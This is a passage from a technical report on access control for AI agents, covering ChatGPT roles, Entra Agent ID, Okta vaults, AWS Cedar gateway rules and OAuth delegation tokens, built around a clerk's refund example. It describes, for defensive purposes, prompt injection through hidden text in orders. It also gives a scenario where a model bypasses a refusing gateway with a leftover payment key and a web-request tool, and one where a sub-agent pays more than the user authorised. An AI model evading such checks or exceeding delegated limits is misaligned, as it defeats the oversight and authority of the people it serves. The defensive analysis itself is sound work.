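ChatGPT's business plans give each company a workspace, where staff chat with the model and connect it to other services through apps. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* lists custom roles as available on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, but does not list the cheaper Business plan. Custom roles control access to features such as web search, particular models and plugins, which are packages that can contain apps. Separate built-in roles, such as Member, Admin and Owner, determine who can administer the workspace.

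Most permissions in a custom role can be on, off or set to inherit the workspace's default. A member has a permission if any of their roles grants it, so turning it off in one role may not remove it. For example, if the shop turns plugins off in its clerk role but all employees also have a general role with plugins on, clerks can still use plugins. The exception is Lockdown Mode, a special role setting that can block network features even if another role allows them.

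In Anthropic's Claude Enterprise, a role-controlled feature is available only when both the organisation's setting and the role's setting are on. An administrator can therefore switch such a feature off for everyone without checking each role.

Access to individual apps matters most for the refund. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* distinguishes three settings:

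- Role access controls who can use an app.
- Actions control what the app can do, such as reading or writing.
- Permissions control when ChatGPT asks the user before it acts.

On ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, the shop could make the payment company's app available only to managers. If a clerk then asked ChatGPT to issue a refund, the model would have no payment app to call. On the Business plan, administrators can only switch an app on or off for the whole workspace, so giving it to managers would also give it to clerks.

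Even then, a clerk's refund might fail on ChatGPT Business, because many apps require each person to connect their own account, and the outside service still applies that account's permissions. If the clerk's payment account can't issue refunds, ChatGPT can't issue them for the clerk either. But some apps use a connection that an administrator manages for the whole workspace, in which case the payment company may again be unable to tell clerks from managers.

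Enterprise administrators can also restrict the inputs of a tool call. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) gives examples such as an email tool that accepts only recipients in approved domains and a GitHub tool that reads only the company's own repositories. These rules apply whatever the model outputs, so text hidden in a customer's order couldn't make the agent email the order history to an address outside those domains. The rules in OpenAI's examples each constrain a single call, so they would not enforce a daily refund limit.

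The whitepaper, from June 2026, also says that ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before it changes anything in an outside system, but the current administrators' guide says that a company can allow all actions for some apps without further prompts. In either case, any confirmation comes from the person in the chat, so clerks could approve their own refunds.

#### Shared agents in ChatGPT

Staff can also build agents in ChatGPT and share them with colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), roles determine who can use, build and publish these agents, and who can publish one that uses a shared connection. In ChatGPT, an agent can use the connection of the person running it, if the app supports this. In Slack, it generally uses a connection the builder set up, because Slack can't pause a run for each user to log in.

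The same support agent could therefore refuse the clerk a refund in ChatGPT but issue it in Slack. By default, a person must approve actions that change data, but the agent's builder can change that setting, and the approval request may go to the clerk. The shop's best protection is to limit the permission to publish agents with shared connections to a few administrators, who can then check that no shared connection includes refunds before an agent reaches Slack.

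### Free editions and self-hosted tools

Self-hosted agent builders also have free and paid editions, but vendors differ in which roles they include for free. In 2025, the workflow builder n8n left project roles out of its free Community edition, and Flowise offered roles only in its cloud and enterprise versions. Dify's free edition included a fixed set of workspace roles, such as administrator and editor. Langflow offered little beyond a distinction between ordinary users and superusers.

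These differences affect who can open or change a workflow. A workflow's tools typically run on credentials stored with it, whoever starts the run. The paid edition of such a platform would let the shop stop clerks from editing the support agent, but to stop the refund, the shop would still have to add a check to the workflow or use each person's own credentials. On a self-hosted platform, anyone who can administer the server may also be able to read stored credentials directly, whatever their role in the application.

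Langfuse, which competes with LangSmith in recording and testing agents, advertises single sign-on and organisation roles in its free, open-source edition. It says LangSmith reserves role-based access control for Enterprise. That is broadly right for workspace roles, although LangSmith's Plus plan does include organisation roles. Langfuse's roles apply to organisations and projects and cost less. Like LangSmith's workspace roles, they control which staff can reach the recorded data, so they wouldn't stop the clerk either.

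### Who, what and when

The products use similar words for checks on different things. The table shows who holds each role, what the role controls access to, and whether the check applies when an agent calls a tool.

| Product | Subject | Object | Does the role check apply to an agent's tool call? | Plan and published price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith workspace roles | Staff and API keys | Traces, datasets, deployments and keys | No | Enterprise, negotiated; on Plus ($39 a seat), all members are administrators |
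| LangSmith Fleet tool access | Staff | MCP servers and integrations | Yes, but for a whole server or integration | Enterprise, negotiated |
| CrewAI AMP | People, teams and service accounts | Automations, connections, projects and settings | No; it applies when someone starts the automation | Enterprise, negotiated; Basic is free without roles |
| ChatGPT apps | Workspace members | Apps | Yes, through the member's access to the app | Enterprise and Edu |
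| ChatGPT shared agents | Workspace members | Using, building and publishing agents | Not by itself; app settings and the connection also matter | Enterprise and Edu |
| Langfuse | Staff | Organisations and projects | No | Free edition |

In every row, the subject is a person, a group or a program that calls the platform. None of these role systems treats the agent as a principal with its own role, although a Claw's fixed accounts come close to an identity. Most products that give agents identities come from cloud and identity companies, which the next section covers.

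These products therefore "give agents RBAC" only in a narrow sense. They apply RBAC to the staff who work with agents, and Fleet and ChatGPT also apply a person's role to some of the tools an agent uses on that person's behalf. That can stop the clerk's refund if the shop isolates the refund tool and the agent can identify the person it is serving.

### Should access control cost extra?

Vendors have a reasonable case for charging for access control. Although someone working alone doesn't need roles, a company with hundreds of staff needs custom roles, links to its login system and help setting them up. Charging large companies for these lets a vendor keep a free plan or an open-source library for everyone else. CrewAI and LangChain both sell access control together with support and private hosting, which cost money to provide.

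The objection to reserving roles for enterprise plans is that a company needs to separate permissions once it has a second employee, long before it is ready to negotiate an enterprise contract. LangSmith's Plus plan is the clearest example. Its customers pay for each seat, and the plan is meant for teams that build and deploy agents, but they can't give a new colleague read-only access to a workspace, so they can't enforce least privilege on the platform. A fixed Viewer role would meet much of this need without giving away the custom roles and policies that large companies pay for.

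Langfuse's free roles show that a vendor can include this much access control without charging for it. Its price comparison is weaker evidence of what access control costs. In that comparison, a month with 500,000 traces and five users costs $621 on Langfuse and $3,895 on LangSmith Plus. Five Plus seats at $39 each account for only $195, so most of the difference comes from LangSmith's charges for traces and how long it keeps them.

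Charging for delegated authority is harder to defend than charging for custom staff roles. Workato, a platform for automating business processes, lets a workflow act with the credentials of the person who runs it, but only in certain pricing plans (*Runtime user connections*). Without this feature, the workflow uses the identity of whoever connected the application, so a customer may have to run it with one person's authority for everyone or build a separate copy for each level of access.

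LangChain puts the boundary between free and paid features in a better place. It labels Fleet's role-based tool rules as an Enterprise feature but not the choice between an Assistant and a Claw, and the free plan includes Fleet. If the payment system gives clerks and managers separate permissions, a small shop could build its support agent as an Assistant and rely on that system to refuse the clerk's refund, without buying any role features.

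## What do cloud and identity companies sell for agent permissions?

Cloud and identity companies sell directories that give each agent its own account, vaults that hold users' credentials for outside services, and gateways that check each tool call against rules. A company can buy any of these separately, and each affects the clerk's refund differently.

| Product type | What it supplies | What happens to the clerk's refund |
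|---|---|---|
| Directory | An account for each agent and the name of a responsible person | It goes through if the agent's own account may issue refunds |
| Credential vault | The user's own token for an outside service | The payment system refuses it if the clerk's account there can't issue refunds |
| Gateway with a policy service | A decision on each tool call | The gateway refuses it if a rule tests the clerk's role |

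### Accounts for agents

Microsoft's company directory, Entra, holds the accounts that employees log in with, and Entra Agent ID adds accounts designed for agents. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to treat every agent as a separate principal with explicit roles, narrow permissions and a fixed list of tools.

Agent identities come from templates called blueprints. The shop could create one blueprint for support agents and use it to make separate identities for its website and call-centre agents. Compass Security (2026), a security firm that tested the system, found that the credential (a password or certificate) belongs to the blueprint, while the permissions apply to the individual identities. The agent software uses the blueprint's credential to obtain a token for one of the identities. This saves the shop from managing a credential for every agent, but someone who steals the blueprint's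 credential can act as any agent made from it. An agent that issues refunds should therefore not share a blueprint with one that only reads orders.

Every agent identity also needs a sponsor, a person or group who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft separates sponsors from owners, the technical staff who manage an agent's settings and credentials. A sponsor can disable an agent but can't re-enable it, according to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. When a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, an automated workflow can transfer the sponsorship.

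Sponsorship would suit the separate identity the shop could create for its nightly refunds. But the sponsor's own role doesn't limit what the agent can do. An agent sponsored by a clerk can still issue refunds if an administrator has given it that permission.

Giving agents separate identities also doesn't guarantee clear logs. As of June 2026, Entra's audit logs didn't distinguish agents from other accounts by default, according to Microsoft. An agent's actions appeared under the general label for software accounts, so an investigator had to look up each ID to find out whether it belonged to an agent.

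### Which roles an agent can hold

Administrators can assign roles to an agent identity much as they would to an employee. In Microsoft's example, an agent needs to read one store of secret keys, so the administrator gives it a reader role on that store and nothing else. In the NIST model's terms, the agent becomes a user in the user-assignment table.

Giving each agent its own role improves on a service account that several agents share, because each agent can have different permissions. But an agent still has the same permissions whether a clerk or a manager is using it.

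Microsoft stops administrators from giving agents the most powerful directory roles, such as Global Administrator, and some high-risk permissions. In June 2026, its documentation also ruled out custom roles for agents, but Microsoft has since allowed them, according to Entradiff.

To test these limits, Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 of them, about 9%. Many permissions are harmless, but Compass Security classes six of the accepted ones as dangerous, and some had much the same effect as a blocked one. For example, Entra blocked a permission to manage all applications but accepted a similar one that lets its holder add credentials to them. The firm also found no restrictions on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where it could make an agent the Owner of a resource.

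An agent gets none of this access until someone grants it. Microsoft's block list prevents some careless grants, but the shop still has to review what its administrators approve. It also has to check the agent's blueprint, because Compass Security found that permissions inherited from the blueprint don't appear on the agent's own record.

Microsoft (2026) also announced a preview in November of just-in-time access for agents, which gives an agent a privileged role only while it needs it. A temporary refund role would limit how long a mistake could continue. It would not restrict the agent to one refund, so hidden text in an order could still trick the agent into misusing the role while it is active.

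### When the agent acts for a user

Entra can also issue a token to an agent acting for a logged-in user. As described in Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, the support application passes the clerk's token to the agent software. The software exchanges it, together with proof of the agent's identity, for a new token that works at one destination service. The new token represents the clerk and identifies the agent.

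Microsoft says an agent with delegated access can't access more than the user can. In its example, an agent that schedules meetings for Alice can manage only Alice's calendar. The agent also needs the delegated permission itself, much as a refund over MCP needs both the right scope and a user with the right role.

At the support desk, the clerk's own lack of access would stop the refund if the payment service accepts Entra's tokens and checks the clerk's permissions. A service that accepts only an API key could not check those permissions.

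The agent can't ask the clerk for extra permission mid-task. An administrator must approve the delegated permissions in advance, on the blueprint. This avoids the problem with MCP's step-up authorisation, in which a clerk could consent to refunds on a browser page. However, this approval makes refunds available to the agent in every session, so only the user's own access separates clerks from managers.

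Companies can set further conditions through Conditional Access, which controls whether Entra issues a token. A rule might require a second login step or block an agent that Microsoft rates as high-risk. Microsoft says the rules apply to the subject of the token, which is the user when the agent acts for someone and the agent when it acts alone. A rule that blocks the support agent's identity therefore has no effect while the agent works for a clerk. To stop the agent completely, the shop would have to disable its identity.

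Entra evaluates these rules when it issues or renews a token, not on every tool call. It can't treat a £10 refund differently from a £10,000 one, because the model sets the amount later. The rules also don't apply if the agent uses an API key to access a service.

In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) began giving Entra identities to agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and other companies, as a preview within its management product, Agent 365. Microsoft says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. Registering agents lets a company see which ones it has and who is responsible for them, but the same limit applies. If the shop's Amazon-hosted agent holds a payment key, disabling its Entra identity won't stop refunds made with that key.

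### Google's and Okta's directories

Google names each agent using SPIFFE, an open standard for software identities, and installs and manages a certificate that the agent uses to prove its identity. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a new agent starts with two default roles and can write its own logs, call models and use its own memory. Administrators can add roles through allow policies or block access through deny policies.

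If the shop's agents belonged to a broad group, the shop could use a deny policy to keep them out of the payroll files. The denial would hold even if someone later gave the whole group access to the company's storage. Google Cloud also lets administrators set a boundary on the resources a principal can reach, whatever roles it acquires.

These roles cover Google's own cloud services. They can stop the agent from reading a database in Google Cloud, but they can't control whether it issues a refund through an outside payment company. Google has also recently expanded the use of Model Armor, which screens and cleans up agents' traffic, according to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*. Model Armor checks content, so it would find nothing to screen out in a clerk's polite request for a refund.

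Okta sells login services that work across many companies' applications. Its directory can hold an entry for each agent. Okta describes a process that finds an unregistered agent, registers it, assigns it a human owner and applies basic security policies. Okta (2026) offers two products for agents. Agent SSO, released in August, comes with Okta's ordinary single sign-on and gives agents an identity through Cross App Access, an open standard for company-approved connections between applications. Okta for AI Agents extends discovery and governance to all of a customer's agents.

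One of the governance features lets staff review whether an agent still needs each of its connections. Okta says the system can revoke stale connections automatically and record who approved the rest. At the shop, this could remove the agent's link to a payment system it no longer uses. The review concerns the agent's connections, so it wouldn't reveal a problem with a payment link that managers use every day but clerks shouldn't be able to use.

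### Credential vaults

A credential vault stores the tokens that let an agent use a person's account at another service. Okta sells one called Token Vault in Auth0 for AI Agents, its product for developers building their own applications. Google calls its vault an auth manager, and Amazon includes one in AgentCore Identity, part of its Bedrock AgentCore service for running agents.

A vault typically works as follows:

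1. The user connects an account once, by logging in to the outside service and agreeing to the access. The vault keeps the resulting tokens.
2. When a tool needs the account, the tool's code asks the vault for that user's token.
3. The vault checks which agent is asking and returns a token to the code.
4. The tool calls the outside service with the token, and the model receives only the result.

The vault makes no judgement about refunds. It supplies the requester's own credential and leaves the decision to the payment system.

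A token vault has to return the right person's token. Suppose the support software mistakenly keeps a manager's user ID in memory and uses it in the clerk's next session. If the vault accepts a user ID alone, it will return a valid token for the manager. A vault that requires the user's current login token is safer, because the software can't get the manager's login token from the clerk's session. Before buying a product, the shop should ask whether it requires a user ID or a login token.

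Background jobs have no current login token to present, so Okta has added Token Vault Privileged Worker, a feature that lets an agent obtain tokens without an active user session. Okta's *New AI release highlights* (2026) presents it as a replacement for risky workarounds, such as sessions that last for weeks or keys written into the code. It is probably better than either, although the claim is Okta's own. Without a session, the vault has no evidence that the user is present, so the shop should restrict which jobs can use the feature and for which accounts.

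Vaults also improve record-keeping. Google's auth manager links each use of a person's account to the agent that used it, and administrators can withdraw the agent's access without asking the person to change a password.

Keeping the token out of the prompt prevents the model from copying it into an email or a log. The tool can still be misused, because hidden text in a manager's session could trigger a refund that uses the manager's token.

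### A rule that refuses the clerk

Gateways sit between an agent and its tools. AgentCore Gateway, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes a company's tools available to agents, and a service called Policy controls which tool calls are allowed. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules sit outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without involving the agent's developers.

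Administrators write the rules in Cedar, the policy language mentioned earlier. This one lets managers refund up to £100 and lets nobody else issue refunds:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "manager" &&
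  context.input.amount_in_pence <= 10000
};
```

The first three lines inside the brackets limit the rule to a logged-in user, the refund tool and the shop's gateway. The conditions then check the user's role and the refund amount. AWS takes the role from the user's login token and the amount from the arguments of the tool call.

The rule adapts an AWS sample, reproduced in Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, in which the role is "refund-agent" and the amount must be below 200. Despite its name, the role belongs to the user rather than the AI agent, because the gateway reads it from the user's token.

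When the clerk asks for a refund, the request goes through these steps:

1. The support agent sends the refund call to the gateway with the clerk's login token.
2. The gateway validates the token and finds the role "clerk" in it.
3. If the shop has installed an interceptor, its own code can now add facts that the call lacks, such as the order's region.
4. The policy engine tests the rule. The tool matches but the role doesn't, so the rule doesn't permit the call.
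5. No other rule permits it either. Cedar denies anything that no rule allows, so the gateway refuses the call and the payment system receives nothing.

A manager's £80 refund would pass at the fourth step, and the gateway would forward the call to the payment tool.

HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that, in steps three and four, the interceptor runs before the Cedar rules so that the rules can use what it adds. For the regional limit, the interceptor would look up the order in the shop's database. A second interceptor can edit the response, for example to remove the refund tool from the list that a clerk's agent receives.

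Several mistakes could still let the clerk's refund through. Policy can run in a mode that records its decisions without applying them, which is useful for trying out new rules. If the shop forgets to switch to the mode that AWS calls ENFORCE, the log will show a denial and the payment system will show a refund. A later rule could also undo the first. Cedar combines rules like this:

allowed = at least one permit rule matches, and no forbid rule matches

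If a developer adds a rule that permits every logged-in user to call every tool, the clerk's request will match it. The shop can still block the refund with a rule that forbids anyone but a manager from issuing one, because a forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules.

The most tempting mistake is to have the agent send the gateway its own token instead of the clerk's. The gateway then finds no manager role and refuses every refund, including those requested by managers. Someone under pressure to fix this may give the agent's identity the manager role, which lets everybody issue refunds. The agent then has the same broad access as the shop's original service account, even though the shop is paying for a policy service.

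AWS offers a tool that turns plain English into Cedar rules, so the shop doesn't have to write them by hand. It compares the rules with the definitions of the shop's tools and flags any that are too permissive or too strict. AWS says this catches problems before the rules take effect. The tool can probably detect a rule that lets everyone issue refunds, but it can't determine whether the shop counts a shift supervisor as a manager.

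Vendors and consultants often praise these checks for being deterministic, meaning the same request always gets the same answer. Xebia, a consultancy, contrasts this with prompt instructions, which a persuasive message can override. The contrast is fair, but if the role in the token is wrong, a deterministic check will give the same wrong answer every time.

The rule also tests one call at a time, so the shop would still have to enforce a daily limit in the payment tool.

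AWS has also added content checks to the service. Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) describes them as a way to strengthen safety controls without changing the agent's code. They can add to the Cedar rule but can't replace it, for the same reason that Google's Model Armor can't.

### Routes around the gateway

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that intercepts all agent traffic through AgentCore's gateways, so the service doesn't check traffic that takes another route.

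Suppose the shop installs the gateway but leaves the old payment key in the agent's settings. The agent also has a general tool for sending web requests. When the gateway refuses the clerk's refund, the model may use that tool to send the request directly to the payment system, which accepts the key and issues the refund. No Cedar rule is applied to this second request, and the gateway's log shows only the refusal.

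The shop can close this route by moving the payment credential to the gateway, so that the agent no longer holds anything the payment system would accept. It should cancel the old key rather than just delete it from the settings, because copies may remain elsewhere. Blocking network connections from the agent to the payment system adds protection if someone later puts a new key in the wrong place. To test this, an engineer can send a refund request directly from the agent's machine with each credential available there. All of these requests should fail.

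Administrators attach rules to a particular gateway, so a second gateway with access to the refund tool needs its own copy of the refund rule. A credential vault can also let an agent bypass the rule if the agent's code can fetch a manager's payment token and call the payment system directly.

### What vendors had released by December 2026

Vendors announce agent products long before customers can rely on them, and use different names for the early stages. Okta, for instance, has "research release" and "early access" before general availability. The table shows the status of the main products and whose permissions they use.

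| Product | Whose roles or permissions apply | Generally available | Preview or early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Both: roles on the agent, and the user's own access when it acts for someone | Agent identities | Creation wizard, lifecycle policies, temporary roles, identities for other companies' agents |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | In the refund rule, the user's role from the login token | Identity; Policy, since March 2026; content checks, since June 2026 | IAM for agents and Greenlight, two related AWS services |
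| Google Cloud agent identity | Both: cloud roles on the agent, and the user's permissions through the auth manager | Google's guide applies a preview label only to the feature in the next column | Agents' access to sandboxes |
| Okta's agent products | The agent's approved connections, with the user's access at the application | Agent SSO, since August 2026; connections between agents | Access reviews in early access; Agent Gateway in research release |
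| Auth0 for AI Agents | The user, whose token the vault supplies | The main product, since late 2025 | Varies by feature |

The items in the last column could change a buyer's choice. Agent Gateway is Okta's closest equivalent to AgentCore's gateway because it sits between agents and their tools and can enforce policy there. But it is a research release, so a shop that needs to block the clerk's refund today can't depend on it. Okta's generally available products can still identify the clerk to the payment system, if that system supports them.

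AWS previewed IAM for agents in early December 2026. It gives each agent its own identity in Amazon's access-control system, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Greenlight adds rule checks for agents. AWS announced dollar limits at the same time, but these cap a company's spending on models, not the amount an agent refunds.

Microsoft says Agent ID is available to all Entra customers, but Conditional Access for agents requires an Agent 365 licence. A small company without that licence could therefore give its agents identities and sponsors but couldn't set conditions on when they receive tokens.

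### Open-source gateways

Most of this market is commercial. The Agent Security Index listed 16 tools in November 2026, two of them open source. Free MCP gateways are available for companies that want to run their own, and some of these gateways can apply rules much like the Cedar one.

Agentgateway is an example. The software company Solo.io created it and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2025. It reads the user's login token and tests each MCP call against short expressions. The shop would need two:

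```
mcp.tool.name in ["read_order", "send_email"]
mcp.tool.name == "issue_refund" && jwt.role == "manager"
```

A call passes if either line is true. The first lets all logged-in staff read orders and send emails, and the second lets only managers issue refunds. The clerk's refund matches neither, so it doesn't pass. The gateway also removes tools the user can't call from the list the model receives, so the same rules control which tools are listed and which can run.

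Solo.io sells an enterprise edition with support and additional management features. A company that already runs its own login service can enforce the role rule without the enterprise edition, but has to maintain the gateway and respond to security flaws itself.

LiteLLM, a model gateway that also handles MCP, charges for something closer to the role check. In 2025, its free edition could limit which MCP servers a key or team could use, but authentication with a company's own login tokens required the enterprise edition. With the free edition, the shop could create one key for clerks' sessions and another for managers', and have its application choose the key after checking who had logged in. This would stop the clerk's refund, but the gateway would record only which key was used for each call, so the shop would need its own log to show which manager had issued a refund.

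## How can an agent show whose authority it is using?

An agent can present a signed token that identifies both the user who wants the action and the agent carrying it out. OAuth has a standard form for such tokens, and Microsoft's Entra issues tokens of this kind. The standards are less useful when several agents share a task, and they have no general way to cancel authority that has already passed through several tokens.

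### Impersonation and delegation

Suppose Dana, a manager at the shop, asks the support agent to refund £80 on order 1234. The agent's software needs a token that the payment system will accept. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the token identifies only Dana, so the payment system can't tell her from the agent. Under delegation, the token identifies both Dana and the agent.

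A delegation token for the refund could contain these facts, which OAuth calls claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The shop's login service issues and signs the token ("iss"), and only the payment system should accept it ("aud"). It expires at 12:05 UTC on 5 December 2026, which "exp" gives in seconds since 1970. The subject claim, "sub", identifies Dana, whose authority the request uses. The actor claim, "act", identifies the support agent, and without it this would be an impersonation token.

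With either kind, the payment system can refuse the clerk's refund. If the clerk makes the request, "sub" identifies the clerk, so the system can look up the clerk's permissions. But if the system checks only the actor, it applies the agent's permissions instead, just as it would with the shop's shared service account.

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system's log of Dana's refund | Dana | Dana, through the support agent |
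| A lower refund limit for agents than for people | Impossible, because the two look the same | Possible |
| Blocking the agent but not Dana | Impossible from the token alone | Possible |

Impersonation is easier to add to older systems, which already handle user tokens. An organization that relies on it should keep its own record of which requests came from the agent.

### Trading one token for another

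The agent's software gets the new token by trading in an existing one at the authorisation server, which in this case is the shop's login service:

1. Dana logs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies her.
2. The software sends the login service Dana's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also names the payment system and asks for the "refunds:write" scope.
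3. The login service validates both tokens and applies the shop's policy. Dana's token can contain a claim called "may_act", which lists who may act for her, and the login service can use it to refuse anyone else.
4. The login service issues the new token, and the software sends it with the refund request.

An MCP server, which must not forward the token it received, can use the same procedure to get one for the payment system.

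Developers can end up with impersonation by accident. If the software sends only Dana's token, the new token can't show delegation. Even if the software also sends the agent's token, the login service decides whether the new token names the agent. The shop should therefore inspect a real token for the "act" claim before relying on one. Jones and colleagues also warn against letting the software skip proving its own identity to the login service, because anyone who stole one of Dana's tokens could then trade it for tokens that work elsewhere.

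Some systems leave the receiving service to infer the agent from the client ID, which identifies the registered application. This fails when one application hosts several agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format to replace vendors' own conventions. It uses separate claims to identify the application's registration (client ID), the principal who authorises the action (subject) and whoever carries it out (actor). The payment system could then tell the shop's refund agent from its email agent, even if both ran under one registration.

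### What a scope leaves out

Dana's token permits refunds in general, although she asked for one refund of £80. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify a recipient or a task. It also sets no limit on the number of calls and doesn't end when the task does.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, let an application ask for something more specific. Their own example is a transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant's bank account. For Dana's refund, the request could contain:

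```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "identifier": "order-1234",
  "amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "80.00" },
  "recipient": "original-card"
}]
```

The standard supplies general fields such as "actions" and "identifier", and the payment company would define fields for the amount and recipient. If the login service asks Dana for consent, it can show her a request to refund £80 on order 1234 instead of a general request to issue refunds. This makes the consent screen a better defence against text hidden in an order, because she might notice an unexpected amount or order number. The role check is still needed, since a clerk could accept an equally precise request.

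The authorisation server must reject any request that contains a field it doesn't recognise. If the agent's software misspells "amount", the request fails instead of going through without the limit.

Listing several values together can grant more access than a developer intended. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of a request for "read" and "write" access to "contacts" and "photos". That request covers all four combinations, including changing the contacts. An application that needs only to read contacts and change photos must send two separate objects.

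The format also leaves some of Dana's intentions out of reach:

| Limit | Ordinary scope | Rich Authorization Request |
|---|---|---|
| Only refunds | Yes | Yes |
| Only order 1234, £80, to the original card | No | Yes, if the payment company defines the fields |
| Only to resolve this complaint | No | A field can state the purpose, but the payment system can't easily verify it |
| Only until the complaint is closed | No | The token has an expiry time, but no built-in link to the task |

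A fixed expiry time is a poor substitute for the end of a task because, as Surapani and colleagues note, a token can stay valid after its task ends or expire halfway through it. The payment system also has to record that the agent has used the £80 permission, or the agent might make a second refund before the token expires.

Attenuation is harder too, because there is no standard way to tell whether one detailed request is broader or narrower than another. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. An authorisation server therefore needs specific rules for each type of request before it can confirm that an agent is passing on less authority than it received. Applications also have no standard way to look up what a type means. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, so that developers would no longer depend on private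 agreements with each service.

### From user to agent to sub-agent to tool

Now suppose the shop splits the work between a support agent, which handles complaints, and a refund agent, which has the refund tool. Without a token that travels with the work, Dana's authority can get lost like this:

1. Dana asks the support agent to resolve the complaint about order 1234 and refund no more than £80.
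2. The support agent writes a summary of the complaint for the refund agent but leaves out the £80 limit.
3. The refund agent decides that £200 is fair and calls the refund tool with its own credential.
4. The payment system recognises the refund agent, which may issue refunds of any size, and pays £200.

The summary omitted the limit, and Dana's identity was lost when the refund agent used its own credential, so a clerk's request would have had the same result. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem, in which each agent is properly authenticated but the final action is no longer connected to what the user authorised.

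Dana's identity can survive if the refund agent's software makes a second exchange. It trades in the token it received from the support agent for one that contains:

```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "refund-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The outer actor is the one making the request, and the inner actor came before it. Under the token exchange standard, the inner actor is listed only for information, and the payment system must ignore it when deciding whether to allow the refund. So the payment system can't enforce a rule such as "refuse any refund that passed through the agent that reads customer reviews". The shop's login service can enforce that rule during the exchange, while the review agent is still the current actor.

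A token exchange also doesn't guarantee narrower authority, because the standard lets the authorisation server decide whether the new token has a narrower scope than the old one. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that services from different vendors have no shared rules for extending and validating a chain of actors. It proposes six formats, including full, partial and actor-only disclosure of the chain. The shop might prefer partial disclosure if it doesn't want the payment company to learn how it organises its agents.

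The refund agent can also skip the exchange and reuse the support agent's token. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The payment system would then record the support agent as the actor even though the refund agent made the call. A token tied to a cryptographic key prevents this, because its user has to prove possession of the key with each request. The support agent must keep its key private, and the refund agent needs its own token. Key-bound tokens confirm which software made the call, but not whether Dana would accept the reason for it.

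### Tokens that only get narrower

Macaroons are a token format that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2014. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on, without contacting the issuer.

The format depends on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a code that nobody can produce without the key. Suppose the payment company issues the original macaroon and keeps the root key secret. The signatures are:

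signature₀ = HMAC(root key, token identifier)

signatureₙ = HMAC(signatureₙ₋₁, restrictionₙ)

Each new restriction uses the previous signature as its key, and the new signature replaces the old one. For Dana's refund, the chain could work as follows:

1. The payment company gives the shop a macaroon that permits refunds.
2. After checking Dana's role, the shop's application adds "order = 1234" and "amount ≤ £80" and passes the result to the support agent.
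3. The support agent's software adds "expires at 12:05" and passes the result to the refund agent.
4. The refund agent requests £200. The payment company recalculates the signatures from its root key and finds the macaroon genuine, but the amount breaks a restriction, so it refuses.

The refund agent can't remove the £80 limit because it would need an earlier signature, which it never received and can't work out from the later one. The limit is in the token, so the support agent's faulty summary no longer matters. This works only if the shop's software passes on the narrowed macaroon and keeps the original out of the agents' reach.

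Macaroons suit a service that checks tokens it issued itself, because checking them requires the root key. The service also has to be able to check every restriction. If the payment company knows nothing about the shop's regions, adding "region = north" will at best make it refuse the whole request.

Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens apply a similar idea specifically to agents. They are part of the proposed Agent Identity Protocol, which covers both MCP and Agent2Agent. According to Surapani and colleagues, each step in the chain carries a limited permission and evidence of where that permission came from. The payment system could then trace Dana's authority through the support agent to the refund agent and check the limits that applied at each step. Surapani and colleagues treat these tokens as an early proposal. Tool servers would have to adopt them and agree on a vocabulary for the limits,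 and users would have to understand what they were delegating.

### Turning a request into limits

Someone still has to turn "resolve this complaint, but keep it under £80" into restrictions that software can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses this by proposing three linked tokens that extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard that works alongside it. One token identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what the user has authorised the agent to do. A service receiving a request could check all three and trace the action back to a person.

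They also proposed translating permissions from ordinary language into access rules that a person can review. Surapani and colleagues agree that this step is necessary but describe its danger in PAuth, a similar system that derives a task's limits from the user's wording. The wording can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may produce broader limits than the user intended.

The review is therefore the most important part of the proposal. If a model mistakenly turns Dana's request into a permission to refund £800, the signatures will protect the wrong limit from tampering. The shop can reduce this risk by having Dana enter the maximum refund in a form. Its application can then copy the number into the token without a model, but the agent would be less convenient to use.

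### When the company approves instead of the user

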